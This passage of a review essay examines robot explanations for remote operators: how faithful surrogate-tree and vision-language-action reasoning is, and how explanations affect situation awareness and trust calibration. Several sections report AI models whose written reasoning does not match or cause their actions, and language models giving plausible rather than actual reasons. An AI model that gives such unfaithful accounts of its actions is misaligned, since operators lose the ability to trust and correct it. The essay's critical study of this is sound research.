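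Zhang and colleagues compared this method with two others. One gave the language model a log of what the robot had observed and done, and the other gave it no information about the robot's habits. The most revealing cases were those in which the robot's next step would make sense whether it was clearing rubble as soon as it appeared or exploring every room first. When the robot was exploring first, explanations based on the tree identified that strategy in 90% of cases, while the other two methods never did. Without the tree, the language model explained the robot's behavior as an attempt to clear rubble and rescue people without delay, presumably because that is the obvious thing to do in a rescue.

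This is a serious problem for inspection, because operators most need an explanation when a robot behaves unexpectedly. A language model that has only a log may give a plausible reason for the behavior instead of the actual one.

Even with the tree, the explanations in the same ambiguous cases named the robot's specific goal correctly only 35% of the time, and 25% of the time when the exploring robot was heading for something more than one step away. Each percentage is uncertain because it comes from just 20 explanations, which a human expert marked. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues had to know the robots' real reasons to mark the answers, so they used policies with hand-written rules. Their results show that a language model can put a tree's logic into words reasonably well, but don't show whether a tree would capture the reasons of a neural network. This kind of tree also needs structured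 inputs, such as a list of rooms and victims, and cannot work directly from camera images.

Language models also invent facts, such as rubble in an empty room. Explanations based on the tree contained far fewer invented facts than the others. Giving the model a log sometimes led to more invented facts than giving it nothing, apparently because a model given little information makes fewer claims.

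Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict a robot's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. Explanations based on the tree made the odds of a correct prediction about four times as high as with no explanation, and did not differ significantly in effect from a human expert's explanations. The participants also had to mark anything in the explanations that was false or illogical. Their marks were not significantly related to the actual errors, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect such inventions.

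That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the data support. The estimated odds ratio was 1.62, where 1 would mean no ability to spot errors. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from roughly 0.3 to 10, so participants may have had no ability to spot errors or a good deal of it. They were university students who did not know the robots. An experienced operator might notice if an explanation mentioned a valve that does not exist on a familiar deck, but probably not if it gave a made-up reason for the robot's action.

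More worryingly, some participants in the interviews recognised that an explanation did not match the robot's strategy but still liked it as much as the alternative or more, because it could have been true of a different robot. False details also had no clear effect on how well people predicted the next move, so an explanation can evidently be useful even when it is partly false.

Zhang and colleagues accept that their method cannot guarantee that its explanations give the policy's actual reasons. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, just as people manage with rough theories of what their pets are thinking. This is reasonable for predicting a robot's next turn in ordinary conditions, but less convincing when an operator has to decide whether to override the robot in conditions new to both.

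### Robots that write out their own reasoning

Some recent robot models seem to avoid the problem. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. Newer versions first write out reasoning such as "the cup is in the gripper, so move it to the shelf" before producing the movement. Because the same model writes the text and chooses the action, the text might look like a direct record of its reasons.

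A model's stated reasoning may not explain its action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model chose its action. Their strict definition requires the action to follow the text when someone changes the text. If "keep in lane" is replaced with "turn right", the vehicle should turn right. If it stays in its lane, the image must have influenced the steering by a route that bypassed the text.

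Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, carried out interventions of this kind on a simulated robot arm controlled by a model called DeepThinkVLA. They ran the same 100 tasks several times with different text in place of the model's own reasoning:

| Text given to the model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Reasoning with the intended action reversed | 91% |
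| Gibberish | 90% |
| No reasoning | 91% |

None of the differences from the first row is statistically significant, although a sample this size could miss an effect of up to about ten percentage points. Changing the text altered the gripper's commands in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, but the changes in the commands had no clear relation to the meaning of the new text.

Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the model's written reasoning. When the text described an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in only 9.0% of cases. It moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. Some of the cases without movement may not be mismatches, since the model can produce text about grasping a cup while the arm is still on its way there. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. When the text called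 for a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

The model's developers had tried to prevent this result. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) warns that written reasoning may have no causal influence on the model's actions, and that training on examples cannot ensure that it does. The developers therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from success and failure, but the later tests suggest that this was not enough.

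The same researchers found the opposite in a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, the car approached a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's reasoning referred to the green light for traffic going straight, and the car continued. When the researchers substituted reasoning that mentioned the arrow, the car slowed to a stop. They also built a system that corrects faulty reasoning as the model writes it. In 300 difficult driving simulations, the system cut the share that ended in a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%, although the improvement over all 888 simulations was not significant. With the robot arm, a similar system made many more of the statements correct, but the arm did not complete more tasks.

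A statement can therefore describe the scene correctly and still be false as an explanation. If the arm's text is "the gripper is empty, so grasp the pot", the gripper may well be empty, but that may not have influenced what the arm did next. An operator with a good camera view could check whether the gripper was empty, but not whether this affected the arm's action.

Even Alpamayo 1.5 was unreliable in rare situations. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. In 4.6% of cases, Alpamayo 1.5 recognised the hazard in its text and planned a suitable path because of it. In one scene with a cyclist, the text described yielding, but the planned path steered without slowing down. These figures are rough because the images were artificial and another AI model judged the answers. Still, they fit the pattern in the surrogate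 example, where explanations failed most often in the dangerous states.

Foutter and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. They divided the reasoning into a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and checked whether each part agreed with the others and with the planned path. In the starting model, all the parts agreed in only 28% of cases. After training that rewarded agreement as well as accurate paths, the figure rose to 61%. The paths also became more accurate, though slightly less so than with training for accuracy alone. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not guarantee it. As the researchers point out, a model could choose its path from the image alone and still write a consistent justification.

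*Fast ECoT* (2025) proposes another measure: cut the reasoning short and see how much the action changes. A large change indicates that the action depends on the removed part. This measure is useful but incomplete, because the robot arm's actions also depended on its text but did not follow it. A test of faithfulness has to check the direction of the change as well as its size.

These experiments involved cars and tabletop arms, mostly in simulation. An inspection robot might do better or worse, so its manufacturer would need to run the same tests before reasonably assuming that the robot's written reasoning is an accurate explanation.

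### Tying sentences to behaviour

Advocates of explanations could reply to these findings in several ways, one of which is to have the interface give a reason only if it passes a causal test. Before the interface printed "Turning left to avoid a barrier", the software would remove the barrier from the image and check whether the predicted path straightened. If the path stayed the same, the interface would print only "Turning left". The 2021 system already has most of the parts needed for this test. The operator would get fewer reasons, but there would be some evidence for each.

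The test can assess only the causes that someone has listed. If the software has labels for barrels and barriers but not for glare, it cannot report glare, although it could report that no listed object explains the turn. The image-editing network of Smith and Ramamoorthy is less restricted because it can alter any part of the scene. Removing objects convincingly would be harder on a real platform than in simulation, where the software knew the position of every object and had a clean view from above.

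Another response is to state a confidence level with each explanation. MIRIAM's three levels give operators a warning, but the level has to be based on fidelity in situations similar to the current one. In the surrogate example, fidelity is 95% overall but 60% in states similar to wet grating, so a label based on the overall figure would be "high confidence" there when it should be "medium". Chiyah Garcia and colleagues report informal feedback that words such as "probably" could reduce users' confidence in the whole reporting system, and suggest that such words may be unsuitable for high-risk situations. Some loss of confidence would be appropriate, however, if the underlying evidence is weak.

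Engineers can also check explanations against the robot's behaviour. *Do What You Say* (2025) does this before the robot moves, by comparing the robot's written plan with the likely outcome of its actions. An inspection robot's interface could show an alert whenever the text said "slowing down" but the speed did not fall. A check like this would have caught many of the robot arm's contradictions. Foutter and colleagues trained a small model to spot inconsistencies between text, scene and path, and it was right about 87% of the time. That is accurate enough to draw attention to a problem, but not to certify that an explanation is true.

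Mission logs allow slower but more thorough checks. Suppose the legged robot has told its operators forty times that it turned aside because the grating was wet. An engineer could check the weather and camera images for each occasion, then look for times when the robot walked across wet grating. If the robot crossed wet grating under cloud and turned aside from dry grating in bright sun, the explanation would be wrong, however often operators had accepted it. If the logs contain too few of these cases, someone would have to wet the grating on an overcast day and test whether the robot crosses it.

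## Whether explanations raise situation awareness

A true explanation may not improve an operator's situation awareness, because the operator may already know the fact it contains or may miss something on the camera feed while reading it. The obvious test is to give explanations to only some operators, then ask all of them about facts that matter to the mission. The result will depend on what information the operators without explanations have. An operator with only a camera feed can learn a lot from a sentence about why the robot stopped, while one with a live map and a warning icon for poor grip may learn little.

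### The MIRIAM evaluation

The study closest to industrial inspection is the 2018 evaluation of MIRIAM, the chat interface for underwater vehicles that Robb and colleagues developed. It puts a chat window next to SeeTrack, a commercial display with a map and a table of the vehicle's status. The chat announces events and answers typed questions about things such as the vehicle's position, objectives or expected retrieval time.

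Robb and colleagues recruited 16 employees of the company that makes SeeTrack who had all worked on developing it. They wanted experts because novices might have used the chat more just because the map was unfamiliar. Because experts are scarce, the researchers gave everyone both the map and the chat instead of dividing them into groups. Participants watched a simulated mission by a single vehicle at eight times normal speed, with pauses for the eight questions described earlier.

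On average, the participants answered 85.2% of the eight questions correctly, and the lowest score was five. They reported using the chat for an average of 6.3 answers and SeeTrack for 3.9, with answers that used both counted in each figure. This preference for the chat was statistically significant, and it surprised the researchers because the participants had helped to build SeeTrack.

The main finding was that participants who used the chat for more of their answers got more of them right. The correlation was 0.72 after the researchers controlled for spatial thinking, measured with a questionnaire about preference for diagrams and spatial relations. People with a strong preference for these used the chat less and scored lower. The preference explains only a small part of the link, because the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.80 without the control. The controlled correlation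 between using SeeTrack and answering correctly was −0.58. Robb and colleagues concluded that adding chat to the display supports situation awareness whatever the operator's cognitive style.

With only 16 people, the estimate of 0.72 is very uncertain. The usual way to find its margin of error is to convert the correlation to a scale on which the errors are roughly normal, called Fisher's z:

z = ½ × ln(1.72 ÷ 0.28) = 0.908

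standard error = 1 ÷ √(16 − 3 − 1) = 0.289

95% interval for z = 0.908 ± 1.96 × 0.289 = 0.34 to 1.47

The final 1 under the square root accounts for the control variable. Converted back to a correlation, the interval runs from roughly 0.33 to 0.90. The lower end would be modest, while the upper end would mean that chat use almost determined the score. The true interval is probably slightly wider, because the researchers calculated the correlation from ranks.

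The main problem is that nobody did the task without the chat, and a larger sample would not have solved it. These experts might have scored 85% with SeeTrack alone. The correlation cannot show that the chat helped, because people who chose to use it more may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they followed the mission.

The score and the count of chat use, the two quantities in the correlation, also come from the same eight answers. A "don't know" presumably had no source, so it would have lowered both. Someone who looked up the mission's progress in the chat could read an exact percentage, while someone who relied on the map might have had to estimate it. Participants could probably look up answers in the chat during the pauses, which would strengthen the correlation further.

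SeeTrack may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers played a video recording so that everyone saw the same mission, which meant participants could get answers from the chat but presumably could not click on the map. The recording ran at eight times normal speed, so the vehicle's symbol moved quickly across the map, while chat messages stayed in the window. One participant suggested that the speed might also explain why some updates felt too frequent. Robb and colleagues acknowledged that the chat may have benefited from being new and planned longer studies to find out.

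The participants' comments suggest why they liked it. Eight of the 16 praised how easily or quickly they could get information, and one said some of it was hard to find in SeeTrack without expert knowledge. Another thought operators would use the chat to confirm what they were seeing on the map. Participants liked it even though the chat responded appropriately to only about 79% of their inputs, which included misspellings and questions outside its scope.

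The evaluation also provides little evidence about explanations of behaviour, which the team added to the chat only later. *MIRIAM* (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2017), which presented the prototype, listed explaining the causes of a vehicle's actions as future work. The prototype came closest to giving reasons when it diagnosed hardware faults. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that experienced operators will use sentences to get status information when they have the choice, but weak evidence that doing so raises their awareness.

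### Explanations and status displays in a collapsed building

Researchers at Arizona State University did include a comparison group. They varied two things separately: what participants could ask the robot, and what the display showed about it. This gave four conditions:

| | Fixed map of the planned route | Live map and status icons |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions about location only** | Baseline | Status display only |
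| **Any question about the mission** | Explanation only | Both |

Participants joined by video call and watched a recording, made in the computer game *Minecraft*, that looked like a live feed from a robot searching a partly collapsed building. A hidden experimenter typed the robot's answers from a script (a Wizard-of-Oz study). The participants had to report victims, fires, collapses and new openings. Whenever the robot stopped, they also had to work out why, for example because it was stuck or overheating. The mission resumed once they named the right cause or a minute had passed. Each participant did a 14-minute mission with two of these problems and then a 21-minute mission with six. The published statistics imply that 61 people took part, or about 15 in each condition.

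Situation awareness differed by condition (F(3,57) = 5.75, p = .002). The baseline group scored significantly lower than each of the other three groups, which did not differ reliably from one another. With so few people in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference among those three.

The meaning of this result depends on how the researchers scored awareness. Participants earned two points for each victim, five for each change in the building, three for noticing that the robot had a problem and two for naming the cause, and they lost points for mistakes. Naming causes was worth at most 4 of the 52 points in the first mission and 12 of the 118 in the second, or about a tenth. But failing to name a cause could also lower the score indirectly, because each unsolved problem used up a minute of a fixed mission time. A participant who solved none of the six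 problems in the second mission lost six of the 21 minutes available for finding victims.

The baseline group was at a clear disadvantage. Its members could ask the robot where it was but not what was wrong with it, and they had no icons for temperature, battery or gas, so they had to guess from the camera picture. To some extent, therefore, the experimenters marked this group down for lacking information they had withheld. The result still matters, because operators need to know why a robot has stopped. It shows that they do worse without that information, which is a much weaker claim than that explanations in sentences improve awareness.

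The score also measured performance. The researchers treated situation awareness and team effectiveness as equivalent in their design. They recommended validating the points system before others adopt it. Participants could make as many guesses as they liked within the minute, so someone could name the right cause by trying every likely one, without understanding the situation.

Although the conditions were labelled "explanation" and "status", the experiment compared asking the robot with looking at a display more than it compared giving reasons with reporting states. The sample questions for the explanation conditions included "Why are you stopped?", but also "Are you stuck?" and "Is that a fire?", which are about the state of the robot or the building. And a participant who saw the robot stop and the temperature icon change could infer that it had stopped because it overheated.

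The researchers suggested that explanations may be essential to situation awareness in uncertain conditions, partly because the group with only the status display had a lower average score than the groups with explanations. That difference was not statistically significant, so although explanations may have helped, this experiment cannot establish that they did.

The baseline group reported the highest workload, significantly more than the group with the status display (p = .034) and the group with both the display and explanations (p = .003). The explanation-only group fell between these, and its workload did not differ reliably from any other group's. These results are more encouraging than the researchers' discussion implies. They describe higher workload as a drawback of full explanations, possibly because participants had more text to read. Working out what was wrong with the robot seems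 to have been at least as demanding as reading about it.

Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between conditions (F(3,57) = 2.05, p = .117). Trust in the whole team, measured with a separate questionnaire, did differ and was lowest in the baseline group. Trust in the robot fell sharply from the first mission to the second, when the robot ran into more problems, and there was no sign that explanations reduced the drop. Awareness scores also fell in the second mission, when participants had more to report.

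### Warnings, touch and mixed reality

Numerical warnings are an alternative to sentences for getting an operator's attention. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested them in a mock disaster site. Participants had five minutes to find victims with a wheeled robot while also judging whether pairs of shapes were identical. The robot drove itself along a set route, but participants could take over at any time.

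In one of two trials, the display included scores between 0 and 1 for radiation, signs of human activity, and noise in the laser readings the robot used to navigate. A sound played when a score rose. With these scores, participants were quicker to switch between autonomous and manual driving when the situation changed (p = .040). They also reported a lower workload (p = .007) and more trust in their own awareness (p = .031). They tended to find more victims, but this difference was not significant.

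Ruan and colleagues did not test what the participants knew. They had advised participants to switch to manual driving when the situation changed, so the sound could have prompted a faster switch even if a participant did not understand the reason for it. Some participants waited for the three-second sound to finish before acting, which the researchers thought wasted time.

The statistical evidence is also weak. Ruan and colleagues recruited 16 people, analysed data from 14, and made 12 comparisons without correcting for the number of tests. A strict correction would require a p-value below about .004, and none of the results meets it. They justified leaving out the correction by calling the study exploratory, which is reasonable as long as others treat the results as ideas to test. Each condition also had its own arena. Six participants found the arena used without the scores harder, while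 three found the other harder, so the layout may have contributed to the differences.

Participants who had little trust in the system tended to drive the robot themselves when the display showed the scores, but mostly left the robot to drive when it did not. Ruan and colleagues suggest that people need to feel aware of their surroundings before they are confident enough to take over. If so, poor awareness could make an operator rely on a robot they do not trust. The pattern deserves a larger study, and it may not hold for the most sceptical operators, because the researchers excluded one participant who never used the autonomous mode and expressed "zero trust in any robot system".

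In *SPIRIT*, Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026) used touch and mixed reality to tell operators how confident a robot was. They tested how well people could use the robot, an arm on a suspended platform, to grasp an industrial valve out of their direct view. A neural network estimates where the valve is, and the system uses the estimate to guide the operator's hand through a force-feedback controller. If the estimate becomes too uncertain, the system turns the guidance off and gives the operator full control. The operator can feel this change. A mixed-reality headset shows the robot's confidence and how much control the operator has, and the system also gives audio cues.

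Fifteen people with little or no experience of operating such robots tried the control method. When the researchers simulated a failure of the neural network, everyone completed the task with the system that could turn off its guidance, compared with 40% when the faulty guidance stayed on. This is a strong result for the control method but not evidence of better awareness, because turning off a misleading force helps operators even if they never notice that the robot's confidence has dropped.

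The evidence on awareness comes from five statements that participants rated from 1 to 8 at the end. On average, they rated their awareness of the robots' positions and actions 5.1 and their ability to anticipate the robot 5.2. They rated the headset 6.8 for helping them understand how control was shifting. Lee and colleagues did not report separate ratings for each version of the system, so readers cannot tell whether touch or mixed reality raised awareness. The gap between the scores suggests that people can find a display helpful without feeling especially well informed.

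### Reasons in control rooms and on ships

Research on other kinds of automation provides better comparisons. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments that varied how much an automated system revealed about its workings. Only nine measured situation awareness. Some of these found an improvement and others no effect, but none found a decline. Most of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

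The most relevant experiments are three with licensed nuclear plant operators, reported by Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In the first, the automation gave feedback about what equipment had failed but not why, and operators rated their awareness no higher than with a traditional interface. In the second, operators who received verbal feedback that included the reason for the failure rated their awareness higher than did those who heard only what had failed or received no verbal feedback.

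This comparison comes close to separating the effect of an explanation from that of a status message, and the explanation did better. The operators were also qualified for the job. However, they rated their own awareness with SART, so the result shows only that they felt better informed.

The third experiment is less encouraging for inspection robots. The automation now carried out whole procedures across the plant, and separate displays showed what it had done and was doing. Awareness did not improve, and operators became worse at detecting abnormal changes in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators may have struggled to monitor the plant and the automation at once, and that the displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about applying the earlier findings to automation that acts as an agent. A robot that plans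 its own route is more like this kind of automation than like a controller for a single pump. An operator who reads the robot's explanations in a separate window might also miss a leak on the camera feed.

Self-ratings can also miss a real improvement. In one experiment in the review, a helicopter crew's display was tested with and without symbols for an automated system's reasoning, the likely results of its plans and their uncertainty. Participants answered more freeze questions correctly with the symbols, but their SART ratings did not rise. This is a reason not to dismiss explanations just because operators do not report greater awareness.

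Another experiment in the review tested messages from a robot that participants supervised as it moved around. One version used messages such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". The other added that the robot was turning to avoid a collision. The longer messages did not improve awareness. This is little evidence about whether reasons help, because both versions gave a reason and the longer one only added a purpose that almost anyone would have guessed.

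Remote supervision of ships is a closer parallel to offshore inspection. Van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes operators who monitor autonomous ships remotely and take over when necessary, possibly with no navigator on board to judge the risk of a collision. In a later experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. The information came in four versions, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

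More information improved the navigators' awareness without increasing their workload. It was particularly useful in complex traffic, where the system's reasoning was otherwise harder to understand. But the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when they could also see its reasoning, and the researchers warn against applying the results too readily to urgent situations. A remote operator has a few more seconds to read when the robot is waiting safely on a walkway, but not when it is sliding towards an edge.

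This experiment is good evidence that showing a system's reasoning can help qualified people understand it. Part of the benefit is expected, though, because people who can see the reasoning should find it easier to answer questions about it. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that includes this work, calls transparency an important prerequisite for safe and effective supervision. The experiment supports showing reasons to operators, but it did not test whether sentences convey them better than symbols.

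### Explanation against nothing, and against a good display

Whether an explanation is worth adding depends on what information the operator already has. The evidence is fairly favourable when explanations are compared with no explanation. In the collapsed-building study, people who could ask the robot what was wrong did better than those who could ask only where it was, because a camera feed does not show the robot's temperature or battery level. Operators who have only video and a fixed map should benefit from almost any reliable account of why the robot has stopped.

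Sentences have not been shown to raise situation awareness more than a good display does. In the collapsed-building experiment, people who could question the robot did not differ reliably in awareness from people who had a live map and icons. People who had both were not reliably more aware than people with the display alone, and this comparison matters most to a site with a modern interface. The second nuclear experiment suggests that adding reasons may help, but only with how aware operators feel. MIRIAM participants preferred chat to a familiar display, which shows that people find sentences convenient. That would be useful even if their awareness stayed the same.

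Explanations may also help with some events and not others. A red battery icon is enough when the inspection robot stops because its battery is flat. But if the robot stops because the grating ahead is wet and it has found no dry way back to its route, a graphical display can convey this only if its designers anticipated both facts and found a clear way to show how they are connected, whereas a sentence can do so easily. An experiment that averages over a whole mission could miss a benefit limited to events of this second kind.

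A fair test would give every operator the same live map, with the wet grating marked on it, and give half of them explanations as well. The experimenter would pause the mission, hide the whole display and ask questions that neither the map nor the explanations answer directly, such as which gauges the robot could still reach if the grating stayed wet all day. Something unexpected, such as a dripping valve, should also appear on the camera feed while the explanation is on the screen. Explanations would have improved on a good display if the operators who read them answered more questions correctly and were no more likely to miss the valve.

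## Whether explanations raise trust, and whether that trust is warranted

Much of the interest in explanations for inspection robots comes from the belief that people trust a robot less when they cannot see it. Hastie and colleagues support this belief by citing Bainbridge and colleagues' 2008 paper, *The Effect of Presence on Human-Robot Interaction*. Explanations can supply some of the information operators lose by being far from the robot, but operators still cannot reach its stop button. Some of the lower trust may therefore be justified, since a robot that fails far from help is harder to recover.

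Designers can also raise trust without giving the operator any information about reliability. Hastie and colleagues cite a finding that drivers trusted a self-driving car's features more when the car had a name and a voice, neither of which improves its driving. This finding was another of their reasons for proposing a go-between robot with a moving face. If such an interface raises trust, someone still has to check whether operators are relying on the robots in the right cases.

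### Handing over control in an emergency

Hastie and colleagues tested this "mediator" robot on 25 people from their campus. Participants had three minutes to find an emergency on an imaginary oil rig, resolve it with a team of robots and assess the damage. A hidden experimenter helped run the mediator. In one version, participants chose which robots to send and where. In the other, they approved the mediator's proposals, such as sending a Husky to the fire. Everyone did both versions, half in each order, and filled in the 14-item trust questionnaire after each.

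Trust did not differ significantly between the versions. Hastie and colleagues then grouped participants by which version they used first and found a difference on one item, which asked what percentage of the time the mediator would make errors. The median answer was 10% among people who began by approving proposals and 20% among those who began by choosing the robots themselves. They concluded that handing over control leads to higher trust, at least at first.

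This is weak evidence because, if the 14 items were independent and order had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Answers to trust items tend to be correlated, so the true chance is probably lower, but one significant result out of 14 is not surprising. The published test statistic, 429.5, is also too large for 25 answers, whose ranks add up to only 325. The researchers presumably pooled both questionnaires from each person, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

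The study also varied who made the decisions, not whether the mediator explained anything. The mediator's error rate is unknown, so there is no way to tell whether 10% or 20% was the better estimate.

### A scouting robot that gives its reasons

Better evidence comes from online experiments with a simulated robot that scouts buildings for danger. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested explanations that the robot's own software generated. The robot searched each building first with a camera, a microphone and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, then recommended whether its human teammate should put on protective gear. As in remote inspection, the person had to act on a robot's judgement about a place they had not seen.

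The robot chose its recommendations using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for acting on uncertain information. The model holds a probability for each possible threat and updates it with every sensor reading. It then calculates the likely injuries and time taken under each recommendation, and picks the best. Templates can turn parts of this calculation into sentences, so that a probability of 0.78 that a café is dangerous becomes "I am 78% confident about this assessment". These sentences come from the same numbers as the recommendation, so nobody has to infer the reasons from behaviour, as they would with a neural network.

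Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 140. Each person worked with one version of the robot on three missions of eight buildings each. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without protective gear died in the simulation and had to search the whole town again, but putting on the gear took about 30 seconds. One robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera and sometimes declared a building safe with gunmen inside.

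Some participants got only the robot's verdict. Others also got its confidence level or a description of what its three sensors had detected. The results for the faulty robot were:

| | Verdict only | With confidence level | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
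| Missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

Both kinds of explanation significantly increased trust, correct decisions and completed missions. Participants also followed more recommendations, but this increase was not significant. With only 18 to 31 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real increase of this size.

With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference to any of these measures. Trust was already 6.39 without them, and participants followed 93.4% of the recommendations. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who never saw the robot make a mistake had no reason to study its explanations.

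Participants who got only the verdict rated the perfect robot about two points higher than the faulty one. With confidence levels added, the gap almost disappeared, at 6.18 to 6.15. This looks worrying, because explanations seem to have persuaded people that a robot with a broken camera was as capable as one with no faults. Wang and colleagues offer the more favourable interpretation that a faulty robot really is more useful when its messages help people decide whether to follow it.

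The questionnaire's average score cannot show whether participants noticed the camera fault, because it combines answers about many things. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reproduces the ability scale from this line of experiments, and only two of its 13 items are specifically about the camera. A participant who gave the lowest possible rating on those two items and the highest on the other 11 would average 6.08, almost exactly what the groups with explanations scored. Someone who had never noticed the fault could have the same average.

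### Explanations that leave trust unchanged

A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), provides some evidence against sceptics' worry that people will trust a robot more just because it gives reasons. It included an earlier kind of explanation that described the readings of two sensors but left out the microphone. With the faulty robot, trust was 4.28 with these explanations and 4.31 with the verdict alone. The share of correct decisions was 74.0% with the explanations and 71.9% with the verdict alone.

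This seems to be because people could not use these explanations to catch the robot's mistakes. When the camera detected no gunmen, a participant who suspected a fault still did not know whether the building was safe. The microphone provided an independent check, because if it picked up an unfriendly conversation in a building that appeared empty, the participant had a reason to put on gear. The two-sensor explanations were fluent, relevant and longer than some of the others, since they also described the drawbacks of entering with and without gear, but people trusted the robot more only when the explanations helped them decide.

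The two papers appear to draw on the same participants, so the second does not replicate the first, but it does reveal two weaknesses in the experiment. First, the researchers ran it in two rounds and added the helpful explanations in the second round, so the people who got them were recruited separately from those who got only a verdict. Second, the researchers analysed only 81 of the 100 people assigned to the helpful explanations. Incomplete entries occurred only among people given explanations, and those who dropped out may have found the text tedious or the robot useless.

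The dropouts probably do not account for the whole effect. If everyone missing from the faulty-robot groups had decided no better than people without explanations, correct decisions would still be about 87% with confidence levels and 83% with sensor readings, well above 72%. The extra reading does seem to have been a burden, though, and an operator on a twelve-hour shift cannot abandon the robot as easily as an online participant.

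### Counting right and wrong acceptances

More trust and more correct decisions might seem enough to show that explanations are working. But both can rise while the operator gets worse at spotting the robot's mistakes. In this invented example, an inspection robot makes 100 calls about whether a walkway is safe to cross, and 80 are right. The operator accepts or overrides each one:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
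|---|---|---|
| Right calls accepted | 60 | 76 |
| Right calls overridden | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong calls accepted | 8 | 18 |
| Wrong calls overridden | 12 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 78 |

Correct decisions rise from 72 to 78 because the operator stops overriding so many good calls. Wrong acceptances more than double. If a needless override costs one unit, such as a short delay, and a wrong acceptance costs ten, the totals are:

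without explanations: 20 × 1 + 8 × 10 = 100

with explanations: 4 × 1 + 18 × 10 = 184

The two totals would be equal if a wrong acceptance did 1.6 times as much harm as a needless override. Above that ratio, the explanations do more harm than good. On an offshore platform, where an override might cause a ten-minute delay and a wrong acceptance might send the robot over an edge, the ratio could easily be far higher than 10.

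On a trust questionnaire, this would probably count as a success, since the operator now accepts 94 calls instead of 68. The loss of calibration is visible only when right and wrong calls are counted separately. Without explanations, the operator accepts 75% of the right calls and 40% of the wrong ones, a gap of 35 percentage points. With explanations, the operator accepts 95% and 90%, a gap of five points, and so barely distinguishes right calls from wrong ones. Someone who accepted every call without looking would make 80 correct decisions, two more than the operator makes with explanations.

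By the same comparison, Wang and colleagues' participants did much better than the operator in the example. The researchers report that the faulty robot had an error rate of 16.7%, so a person who always obeyed it would have been right about 83% of the time. The group given confidence levels was right 91.9% of the time on average, and the group given sensor readings 87.0%, so both must have rejected some of the robot's bad advice.

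The published averages also allow an estimate of how much. A correct decision means either following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so:

wrong advice followed = (recommendations followed − correct decisions + wrong advice given) ÷ 2

For people without explanations, this gives (74.2 − 71.9 + 16.7) ÷ 2 = 9.5% of all decisions. Repeating the calculation for each group gives:

| | Verdict only | With confidence level | With sensor readings |
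|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong advice followed | 57% | 28% | 34% |

These percentages are rough, because a death restarted the search and participants did not all face the same mix of buildings. Gurney and colleagues later gave the error rate as 20%, which changes the percentages by only a few points. With either error rate, explanations made people more willing to follow good advice and less willing to follow bad advice, which is what calibrated trust should achieve.

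The explanations could do this because the robot's output showed some uncertainty when it was wrong. Its other sensors still worked, so a missed gunman often produced conflicting readings and a lower confidence level. A learned policy may not show this uncertainty. If a legged robot's neural network was never exposed to an oily deck, it may classify the surface as dry with high confidence, and an explanation that repeats this would encourage the operator to accept the mistake. The outcome could then resemble the invented example.

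A test of calibrated trust therefore needs a robot that is sometimes wrong, ideally in the ways it would be wrong at work, and a record of whether the operator accepted each recommendation. The experiment could not have revealed overtrust because the robot's recommendations were always correct. There is no settled way to run such tests. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that researchers lack a standard metric or protocol for comparing explanation methods and rely on intuition or improvised measures.

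Reading time is another drawback of explanations that a trust score does not measure. Nayyar et al. (2020) point out that explanations from a robot guiding people out of a burning building might persuade more of them to follow it, but might also slow the evacuation.

### A robot that learns from its mistakes

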